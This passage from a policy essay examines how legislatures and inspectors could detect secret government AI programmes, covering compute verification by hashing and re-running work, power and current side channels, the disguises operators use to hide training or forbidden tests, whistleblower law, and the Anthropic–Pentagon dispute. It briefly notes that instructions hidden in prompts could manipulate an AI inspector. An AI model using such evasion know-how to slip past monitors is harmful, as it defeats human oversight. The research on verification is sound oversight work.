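Foreign intelligence services are among the organisations best able to find a large secret site. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists this as an objection to the idea that governments would run such projects in secret. If China would probably discover an American project anyway, the United States has less reason to hide it from China. But a government that mainly wants to hide a project from its own legislature or testing institute could accept that a rival knows, especially if the rival keeps quiet to protect its sources.

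Rival governments do sometimes disclose what they find. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and it also made the accusation public. American images supported the finding, and Western pressure stopped the planned test. South African legislators heard the accusation, but it came from a hostile state, and their own government denied that it was developing nuclear weapons. Parliament received official confirmation only in March 1993, more than fifteen years after the two foreign governments learned of the site, when President F. W. de Klerk told it that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them.

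Evidence collected at home often goes to the executive. In the United States, banks report suspicious payments to a Treasury bureau, the Department of Homeland Security runs customs, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run the spy satellites. A legislature that suspects one of these departments may have to ask that department for the evidence. Chipmakers, builders and electricity companies each know about their own part of a project, but contracts or secrecy rules may prevent them from discussing it.

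Legislators can look for large sites independently. They can buy commercial satellite images, although American law lets the government cite national security to restrict what licensed satellites photograph. They can also look for construction permits. Data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and local authorities often publish the applications. Federal sites generally need these permits too, but the president can exempt them.

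People who find an undeclared facility may learn only that the building exists. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a commercial data centre it has mapped in detail, and the users of government sites are harder to identify. The NSA announced its data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, before building it, and the press reported its planned power supply of about 65 MW. In 2014 a state records committee ordered the town to release figures for the centre's water use after a newspaper asked for them. Someone could use those figures to help estimate how hard the cooling system was working, but not to find out which programs the computers were running or whether anyone had tested those programs.

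## Checking the work done in declared data centres

Inspectors could in principle check most of the work done in a known data centre without seeing the operator's models or data. The methods are unfinished, and they suit large training runs far better than the invented ministry's fourth system, because adapting an existing model takes little computing and testing one looks like ordinary use.

Suppose the ministry shares a declared data centre of 10,000 chips with other departments. The law lets it run approved models there, but not train or test new ones without telling the testing institute. Inspectors can count the chips and photograph the halls, but a chip running the approved translator looks the same as one running the fourth system. Inspectors therefore need workload verification to check that the computations on the chips were the ones the operator declared. The operator will not simply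 hand over its logs, because they contain police files and could let an inspector copy the models.

### Commit, sample, re-run, compare

The operator first divides its work into segments, such as one chip running for one hour. For each segment, it records the model, inputs, outputs and settings, then puts the record through a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to build a second file with the same string. The operator sends the string, called a hash, to the inspectors and keeps the record. This step, called a commitment, stops the operator from changing its account of the segment later, while keeping its contents hidden from the inspectors.

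The inspectors must wait until the commitments arrive before choosing segments at random, because an operator that knew the sample in advance could write accurate records for those segments and false ones for the rest. The operator then loads the records for the chosen segments into a sealed computing room, where a program checks whether they match the hashes.

Computers in the room then repeat the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes how. For training, the computers re-run the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model, and see whether the first leads to the second. For ordinary use, they give the declared model the recorded prompts and compare its answers with the recorded ones. In both cases, the only information that leaves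 the room is whether the work passed the check.

An operator might forge a record that re-runs correctly although the work never took place. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require a random starting point and a random order for the training data, or test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as real models tend to. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences, and new kinds of forgery remain possible.

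Inspectors also need some assurance that the operator has not left work out of its records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for comment, proposes using devices called network taps to produce the commitments. A tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips and sends out only hashes of it. The operator keeps the full traffic and an index of which part belongs to which job. If the operator cannot later produce the traffic behind a hash, it fails the check.

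The sealed room is hard to build because both sides have to trust the computers in it. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". According to the working draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore proposes that each side and a third party bring their own computers. All three computers receive the same inputs, and no verdict leaves the room until they agree. Fast commercial chips can still do the heavy computation. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, then compares their answer with the operator's.

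Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the room. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveals nothing else. The draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass would take about half a second without the proof, so inspectors could use such proofs only for small samples.

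### Why honest re-runs can differ

Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same AI computation can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101.

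A large model does billions of additions for each word. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator splits the model among chips, and how many requests the chips handle together. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

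Inspectors can either eliminate chance differences between the original run and a re-run or allow for them. The working draft argues that exact re-runs are possible if the operator records the details that affect rounding. Only one of these details, the number of requests handled together, changes from moment to moment in ordinary use. The draft's author has demonstrated exact re-runs with an emulator for a 4-billion-parameter model, though the emulator was not built for speed. Baker and colleagues also expect operators to be able to control random hardware behaviour cheaply when a model is in use. For training, they cite some experiments in which chance differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

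The other option is to accept any result close enough to the record. Allowing a larger difference leaves more room for hidden work, but if inspectors allow too little, they will accuse honest operators of cheating.

A mismatch therefore does not prove cheating. It could also come from a faulty chip, a stray particle that flips a bit in memory, or a mistake in the inspectors' own software. The draft calls for testing to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of either error or bad faith. It does not specify those steps.

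### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false, a random check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest one. The chance that n checks all do so is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of segments break the rules and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one of those segments is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For any small fraction f of rule-breaking segments, inspectors need roughly 3 ÷ f checks to reach 95%. That number barely depends on the size of the data centre, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million segments as for a hundred thousand.

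The formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If that happens only half the time, the chance of detection in this example falls to about 78%. More checks also produce more false alarms. If one honest segment in 100 fails by accident, 300 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an accidental failure rate of less than about one honest segment in 5,800.

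The next table applies the formula to the 10,000-chip data centre over 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, divided into segments of one chip-hour. It uses the same chip speed as the earlier examples and assumes that the operator has recorded the hidden work as permitted work. It also assumes that the hacking tests process a billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

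| Hidden work | Chip-hours | Share of the month's work | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on every chip for ten days | 2.4 million | 33% | 8 |
| The fourth system's further training | 4,200 | 0.06% | 5,200 |
| The fourth system's hacking tests | 140 | 0.002% | 155,000 |

Inspectors could expose the large run with a handful of checks. Even the last row is feasible, since 155,000 chip-hours is about 2% of the month's work and about 215 chips could re-run it in a month. The working draft's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

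However, the formula doesn't cover work or chips that the operator left out of the record. If the fourth system ran on an unlisted rack, there would be no record of it to sample, and all 155,000 checks could pass.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

To find missing work, inspectors need an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a registry of chip activity and inspectors work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. If the data centre's records covered 6.9 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours, the missing 300,000 would be enough to repeat the fourth system's further training about 70 times.

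Inspectors cannot rely on comparing hours alone, because a chip may do very little while switched on. Baker and colleagues put the share of a chip's capacity in use at from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have written the software. A chip that appears occupied all day may therefore have spare capacity to run a second job.

A model in use has to receive prompts and send out answers, so network traffic that no declared job explains is a reason to investigate. Chips training a model together exchange much more data, but most of it stays inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues say that manufacturers would have to redesign or modify hardware that sits next to the chips or in the same package to copy all of this data.

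Power meters are easier to install, but a meter reading is harder to interpret. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading can rule out. The total energy a machine uses is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ the average energy each kind uses, and E₀ the overhead for cooling, idle chips and so on. The inspector sees only E. The energy per operation is not fixed, because it depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls.

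Suppose the declared work takes up half of a machine's capacity, and an honest operation might use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. The inspector has to accept readings of up to 1.2 units per declared operation. If the declared operations actually used 0.8 units each, and hidden operations use the same amount, the machine could use 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 25%, of its capacity for hidden work without triggering an alarm. Uncertainty about the overhead would increase this share.

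Measurements on A100 chips gave worse results. Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster than the declared one. It also assumes the worst value of every unknown at once, which may not be possible in a real run. However, one schedule they tested did hide at least 41%. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, and had other restrictions in place, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

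A bound of 5.9% would make it hard to hide a large training run in a declared data centre. But if the same percentage held for all 10,000 chips, it would leave room for about 100 times the computing needed for the fourth system's further training.

### Recognising training from electric current

Researchers have also tried to identify what kind of work a chip is doing, regardless of how much. Each training step has three phases: the model processes some data, and the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error and then updates the parameters. Ordinary use, called inference, involves only the first phase, so training should produce a different pattern in the current a chip draws.

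In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether the current a chip draws shows what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

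They then recorded another 680 samples of training disguised as inference in four ways. The program was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, until an extra rule aimed at the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time.

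*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect hidden training from readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives the method's accuracy as 98% across nine types of chip, falling to 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. The method costs almost nothing and suits a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are running. It is less suited to inspecting the owner of the chips, who could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

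Kimpson instead trained a program only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them.

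The method depends on the recording of permitted work that inspectors make at the start. If the recording leaves out some of the operator's legitimate work, the program raises alarms almost constantly and the inspectors notice. If the operator gets training included in the recording, the program can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test for this by running work they know to be training, but Kimpson found that this test does not reveal every such failure, so they would have to supervise the recording closely.

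All current measurements come from a single chip, and Kimpson's used a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts a disguise in response to it, as a determined government probably would.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into a complete system. To show that a state has followed the rules, inspectors must establish four things: that it described its declared work accurately, that this work was permitted, that its known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A "layer" is a set of similar methods that could establish all four on its own.

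| Layer | How it would work | Main assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Chips must resist tampering, and present ones probably do not |
| Network taps | Separate devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Traffic must be readable; the best version needs new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors re-run samples and check that total computing adds up | Imprecise; needs trusted computers |
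| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Someone who knows must be willing to report |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff must be unable to lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The system covers only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They also leave open how to write rules that make AI safer. They draw on existing research and 18 interviews with experts to outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

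Security features in chips would give the clearest view of the work, but their record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies, and manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Even so, the UK's AI Security Institute used existing features to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

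One way round the weakness of the chips is to put a separate secure processor beside them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes processors that issue a receipt for each piece of work and combine the receipts into a broader statement, such as that a cluster ran only permitted jobs. Inspectors would see the statement but not the receipts. Researchers have yet to work out how to ensure that no extra computing is passed off as training data. Research funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for this family of devices in 2024.

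The layers of checks are meant to back one another up. For example, a state that tampers with sensors needs engineers, who might reveal the tampering. But the taps and sensors would be in the same data halls, so a state that gained control of one might also gain control of the other.

### A jointly trusted data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar design but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. States would build simple devices solely for verification and install them in data centres. They would also build a shared data centre, checked by all parties, where computers could analyse secret material and release only agreed results. This shared data centre would serve as the sealed room for many sites at once.

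They deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Distributed training will lose little efficiency, so the rules have to cover small data centres too.
- Better methods may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even those uses in detail.

On these assumptions, Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. If a government moved a system from a declared data centre into a mobile weapon, most of these methods would therefore no longer work on it.

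That forecast depends heavily on "serious effort". The devices do not yet exist in the necessary form and quantity, and Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could take one sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions in total. The working draft describes a system intended to be built from existing parts in weeks or months, but it also leaves important engineering questions open, such as whether taps can reliably copy the fastest optical links. A few years seems reasonable for trials at cooperative sites, but less so for equipment that has to withstand attack by a major intelligence agency.

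### Why secret evaluations are harder to recognise

Testers use a model much as ordinary users do. Testing does not update the model's parameters, so it lacks the electrical signature that exposed training in the single-chip experiments. It also needs little computing. In the table above, the hacking tests take a thirtieth of the computing used for the fourth system's further training, which was already small. Baker and colleagues say power meters and similar sensors would probably not detect such small-scale use reliably, because it could fall within their margin of error.

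Re-running a sample of the recorded computations shows whether the record is accurate, but the record of a secret evaluation can also be accurate. It might correctly state that a certain model answered certain prompts at a certain time. The ministry breaks the rules by not telling the testing institute about the evaluation, and that omission leaves no trace in the computation.

The model's identity does give inspectors one good clue. The working draft suggests that states commit to every model they train and allow only approved ones to run, even inside the organisation that built them. Further training changes a model's parameters, so the fourth system's hash would not match that of the commercial model it came from. Inspectors could then spot a sampled segment that used it, even if the prompts looked innocent. The rule also has to cover the model's instructions and connected software, because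 the ministry could change those without altering any parameters.

If the ministry used an approved model for forbidden tests, the hash would still match. The draft treats this as the hardest violation to detect. A person or program has to read the sampled prompts and judge their purpose. An AI inspector could do this inside the sealed room and report only its conclusion. But a prompt asking a model to break into a test network could come from a secret hacking programme or from a technician checking the ministry's own defences, and inspectors could not tell which from a list of approved models. The AI inspector can also make mistakes, and instructions hidden in the prompts might manipulate it.

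Confirming that a required test took place is much easier than confirming that no secret test did. If the ministry declares a model, inspectors can run their own tests on it in the sealed room and compare the results with the ministry's. A testing institute with limited money might therefore do better to insist on access to every declared model than to search through billions of prompts for unreported tests.

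### A legislature checking its own government

These methods were designed mainly for use between rival states, each of which has its own engineers, suppliers and spies. Baker and colleagues say that verification would also help domestic regulation, and that the inspected party could be a company or a government. They do not work out how a parliament would use it to check its own executive.

Secrecy should be less of an obstacle when a legislature checks its own government. Rival states need the sealed room because neither will show the other its models, whereas a legislature could send cleared inspectors to read the logs directly. But the executive usually grants the clearances and controls the access lists. A check that releases only a verdict could help legislators, because an agency would find it harder to argue that inspection endangers its sources if no files leave the building.

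Military sites are harder to inspect, because an inspector checking chips may also see weapons, codes or operations. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A legislature could, by law, require agencies to do most of their AI work in a few separate data centres that its inspectors have a permanent right to enter. The secure computing facilities that NSPM-11 required officials to plan would be an obvious place to start. Agencies would probably ask to exempt systems that must run on ships or at the front, and the checks would not apply wherever an exemption was granted.

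Control of the equipment may matter more than access. Rival states each build their own devices and watch the other's, but a legislature has no chip laboratory and would probably have to rely on executive agencies for technical advice. The NSA, which perhaps has the most experience of any US agency in securing and breaking such devices, is also one of the agencies that Congress would want to inspect. The working draft's three computers could be divided among the agency, the legislature's auditor and an independent testing institute. That would protect legislators only if the auditor chose its own supplier, watched the installation and could keep the equipment running when the agency wanted it removed.

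A legislature would also have fewer layers of verification to rely on. It couldn't rely on national intelligence, since the intelligence services work for the government under inspection. Legislators could still interview staff, and they may be able to compel witnesses to answer, which foreign inspectors usually cannot do. If the ministry rents its chips, the cloud company could use a method such as Rahman and Tajdari's to detect undeclared training. But the ministry is the company's customer, so legislators would probably need a law requiring the company to report to them.

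Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when another state will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A legislature could do the same when an agency refuses, and cut off that agency's funding. But to get the records, the legislature might have to go to court, where the executive could delay for years.

Domestic monitoring could also strengthen the executive. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could concentrate information and power. If a government office ran taps in private data centres while classified sites stayed exempt, the office would learn a lot about companies and their customers, but legislators would learn nothing more about the government's own work.

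Commitments may be the part a legislature could adopt soonest. An agency could send a daily set of hashes to an auditor such as the GAO, which could store them without learning what they describe. Years later, a committee, a court or a new government could demand the records and check them against the hashes. The agency could not change the records in the meantime without being detected, and a missing record would show that something was wrong. After a change of government like the one that exposed Chevaline, new ministers could also check whether the files they inherited were the originals, at least for the computers their predecessors had declared.

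## Whistleblowers and contractors as sources of detection

A person who works on or near a small concealed programme is more likely to expose it than any satellite or power meter. The invented ministry's fourth system uses too few chips to stand out, and its tests look like ordinary use, but the people running those tests know what they are for. American law lets an intelligence employee report this to Congress, but the complaint has to pass through an intelligence chief, and an employee punished for making it usually cannot sue. Companies that supply AI models often know less than these employees about how a government uses them. Since November 2026, they have also risked losing federal contracts if they answer Congress without involving the White House.

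### What each insider would see

Few insiders would be able to report a breach, because they would have to know both what the system is and that the ministry hid it from someone entitled to know.

| Insider | What might look wrong | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared researcher | The system itself, its training files and its purpose | Whether the law required a report |
| Safety tester | Results that never go to the testing institute | Whether managers told legislators in private |
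| Auditor or finance officer | Purchases that match no declared system | What the computers run |
| Data-centre staff | Racks missing from the inventory, unexplained work | What the work is for |
| Model supplier's employee | A request for an unusual version or unusual contract terms | How the customer uses the model after delivery |

The researchers and testers could compare their work with the yearly list that the ministry gives parliament. If the list were classified, they might have only a lawyer's assurance that the system was exempt.

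Large programmes have many more potential witnesses than small ones. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in technical papers on commercial models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These figures probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as builders, suppliers and maintenance staff.

### An American employee's route to Congress

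Suppose an American intelligence agency runs the fourth system. Its managers have told the intelligence committees that the system has never processed Americans' records, but one of its testers watched it do so last month. The law gives her this procedure:

1. She reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general of the intelligence community. The term covers serious violations of law in classified intelligence activities, false statements to Congress and wilful withholding of important facts from it. It does not cover differences of opinion about policy.
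2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if it does, to send it to the director of national intelligence.
3. The director has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.

The CIA has a parallel procedure that runs through its own inspector general and director. Under either procedure, the committees should receive a credible complaint within 21 days. If an employee objected only that a lawful, exempt system was too dangerous, her complaint might not get past the inspector general, who could treat it as a policy disagreement.

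In 2019 the procedure failed at the last step. On 12 August an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the inspector general found it credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, withheld it from the committees. The Office of Legal Counsel supported him, concluding that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. After two weeks of public pressure, the committees received the complaint on 25 September, about three weeks late.

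The law has no clear remedy if a director holds back a credible complaint. If the inspector general rejects a complaint, the tester may go to the committees herself, but she must first send the director a statement of her complaint and notice that she plans to contact them. She must then get and follow the director's instructions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, so a director can block her by not replying.

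### The seven-day deadline in section 306

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would close this gap. Under section 306, if the director gave the tester no instructions within seven days, she would no longer need them. The same change would apply at the CIA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes section 306 differently, as requiring inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days. The bill's wording would help the tester more, because she could act if the director didn't respond, without having to make anyone reply.

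Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, welcomed section 306 in his minority views. But he objected that whistleblowers would still have to give the directors the details of their complaints, which some may not want to do for fear of retaliation. The committee voted 9 to 8, along party lines, to reject his amendment restoring protections that it had included in earlier bills, in some cases for five years. It approved the bill 14 to 3 in May 2026, and the full Senate had not yet passed it when the committee published its report in August.

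A complaint can also stall after it reaches the committee. Wyden filed two amendments to the bill's classified annex, about intelligence activities that deeply concerned him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that the amendments had missed the committee's deadline, and the majority defeated Wyden's appeal 9 to 8. Wyden said that he had filed them five days before the meeting and that he could not even discuss the activities there. Nothing public suggests that the activities involve AI, but a senator who learned of the fourth system from a whistleblower could face the same obstacle.

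### Reprisals and their enforcement

An agency is not allowed to punish an employee for a lawful complaint by dismissing, demoting or reassigning her, cutting her pay or revoking her security clearance. Losing her clearance could be as damaging as dismissal, because she cannot do classified work without it.

A tester at an intelligence agency enforces her whistleblower protections mainly inside the executive branch. She first asks her agency's inspector general to review the reprisal. If that fails, she can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend a remedy, but the agency head decides whether to provide it. Most federal employees outside intelligence can take such a case to an independent board and then to court. The tester depends on inspectors general, who have had less protection themselves since the dismissals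 of January 2025.

Whistleblower protections cover complaints to authorised recipients, such as inspectors general and the intelligence committees. They do not allow a whistleblower to give classified information to a reporter. Using official channels first did not protect Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, from prosecution. He complained to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff about waste and privacy violations in surveillance programmes, and later spoke to a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, some under the Espionage Act. They dropped all ten the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

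Section 608 of the Senate bill would require an intelligence agency's top lawyer to notify the intelligence committees whenever the agency refers a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The committees could then ask whether the employee had recently complained, though the notice would not stop a prosecution.

### A contractor's employee

If the tester worked for an intelligence contractor, she could use the same route to the committees. Since 2018 the law has also forbidden the agency and her employer to retaliate against her.

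How well she could enforce that ban would depend on the customer. An employee on an ordinary Pentagon contract can complain to the department's inspector general and, if the department denies relief or takes too long, sue her employer in federal court. The law that allows this excludes the intelligence agencies, so someone running the same tests for the NSA has to rely on the weaker internal reviews. Her employer could also move her to another project and claim that the customer asked for the change. She would then have to show that her complaint was the real reason, possibly with evidence that she isn't allowed to show her own lawyer.

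### Laws written for AI workers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect workers who tell their managers, federal regulators or Congress about AI security flaws, violations of federal law or serious dangers to public safety. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. The Senate referred the bill to committee, and neither chamber is known to have passed it. The bill is aimed at companies, so it would help an employee of the model's supplier but not a civil servant at the ministry.

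In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The channel is meant mainly for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office afterwards. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act.

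The directive covers public employees as well as company staff, so a civil servant could report an ordinary police tool to a national authority. But it leaves national security to the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. Someone who reported the fourth system's closed tests might also learn that the AI Act exempts those tests, so there was no breach to report.

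| Measure | Government programmes | Companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence complaint procedure | Yes | Intelligence contractors' staff | In force |
| Section 306 | Yes | Intelligence contractors' staff | Senate bill |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Yes | Bill, introduced May 2025 |
| AI Office channel | Only where the AI Act applies, and mainly for general-purpose models | Yes | Open since November 2025 |
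| EU Whistleblower Directive, for AI Act breaches | Partly; leaves out national security and classified information | Yes | Applies since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | No | Staff who manage the most serious risks | In force since January 2026 |

The AI-specific measures therefore mostly protect people who report on companies. An official who reports a secret government system has to rely on general whistleblower law, which is weakest for intelligence work.

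### Protecting witnesses from their own state

Baker and colleagues consider a government that might go beyond dismissing an informant and film her, tamper with her computer or block her messages, which ordinary encryption would not prevent. They therefore propose regular in-person visits under an international agreement. Inspectors would secure an office near the workplace, and the state would send relevant staff there. All visits would be the same length, so that a long conversation would not single anyone out.

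Staff would also need a way to compare what they know with what their government has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the relevant declarations on a supervised computer in the office. An employee would read the declarations about her own work while representatives of both sides watched from where they could not see the screen. The inspectors would take only a hash of the declarations, to check that the government had shown its staff the same version it gave the inspectors. If a researcher on the fourth system found no mention of it, she would know that her government had left it out.

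Inspectors could also encourage reporting with training, asylum or money. The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines their tips bring in and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging false accusations by paying only when inspectors can independently confirm an allegation. The two sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, so that inspectors could not use a visit to steal models or code.

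A state trying to avoid exposure would have to accept a building it could not bug, identify the staff who know most, and let them talk there in private. It could agree to all this but leave the forty staff off its list. Baker and colleagues answer that inspectors could check the list against publications and social media, and ask whether a team was unusually small for its declared work. If the state sent impostors, one of them might reveal the deception.

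These checks would work better against a large programme than against forty little-known engineers, because their colleagues on declared projects may never have heard of them. Baker and colleagues concede that enough loyalty and compartmentalisation might defeat the whole scheme. Like the rest of their system, the proposal covers only large-scale work, so it leaves out the fourth system.

A legislature could adapt the visits to its own secure offices, without foreign inspectors, by requiring agencies to send AI staff there in rotation. Staff would then have a routine reason to go, whether or not they had anything to report. But the law would have to cover staff in restricted compartments, and the agency would still draw up the list of names.

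### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can refuse a request, publicise it and pay for a lawsuit that few individual employees could afford. Anthropic did all three after the Pentagon rejected its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes and barred its products from the department's contracts (law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

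Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In March the federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction blocking sanctions against the company while its case continued. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, regards the sanctions as unconstitutional punishment for the company's public refusal. On 27 August the California court agreed that the sanctions were retaliation, found that the designation did not meet the statute's requirements, and made its injunction permanent.

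But in the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerns risks from an "adversary", whereas the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

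*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic has contested the Washington ruling. As of mid-November 2026 the designation was still in force, and the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic's products from its contracts despite the company's victory in California.

The case also shows that a supplier may see little of how its model is used. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of its model for government use, after deployment. If the company cannot access a deployed model, it probably cannot monitor how officials use it. The public learned from the dispute which limits the Pentagon would not accept in writing, but not whether the Pentagon had done any of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out.

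### A check on the state or an unelected veto

Three months after the designations, the White House addressed vendors' power in NSPM-11, its memorandum on national security AI. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that military and intelligence staff depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

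Section 3(b) orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. The requirement also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract for default, which treats the company as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

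Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets section 3(b) as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is reasonable given the dispute with Anthropic, although the text does not explicitly mention use restrictions. Section 2 also forbids unlawful surveillance, so a company that refused to assist with such surveillance could argue that it was following the policy, but the officials who decide whether to end its contract might disagree.

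One argument for seeing vendors as a check on the state is that legislators may know nothing about a secret system, so a supplier's refusal might be the only objection that anyone outside the executive hears. But EFF fears that other companies learned from the sanctions against Anthropic to do what the government wants.

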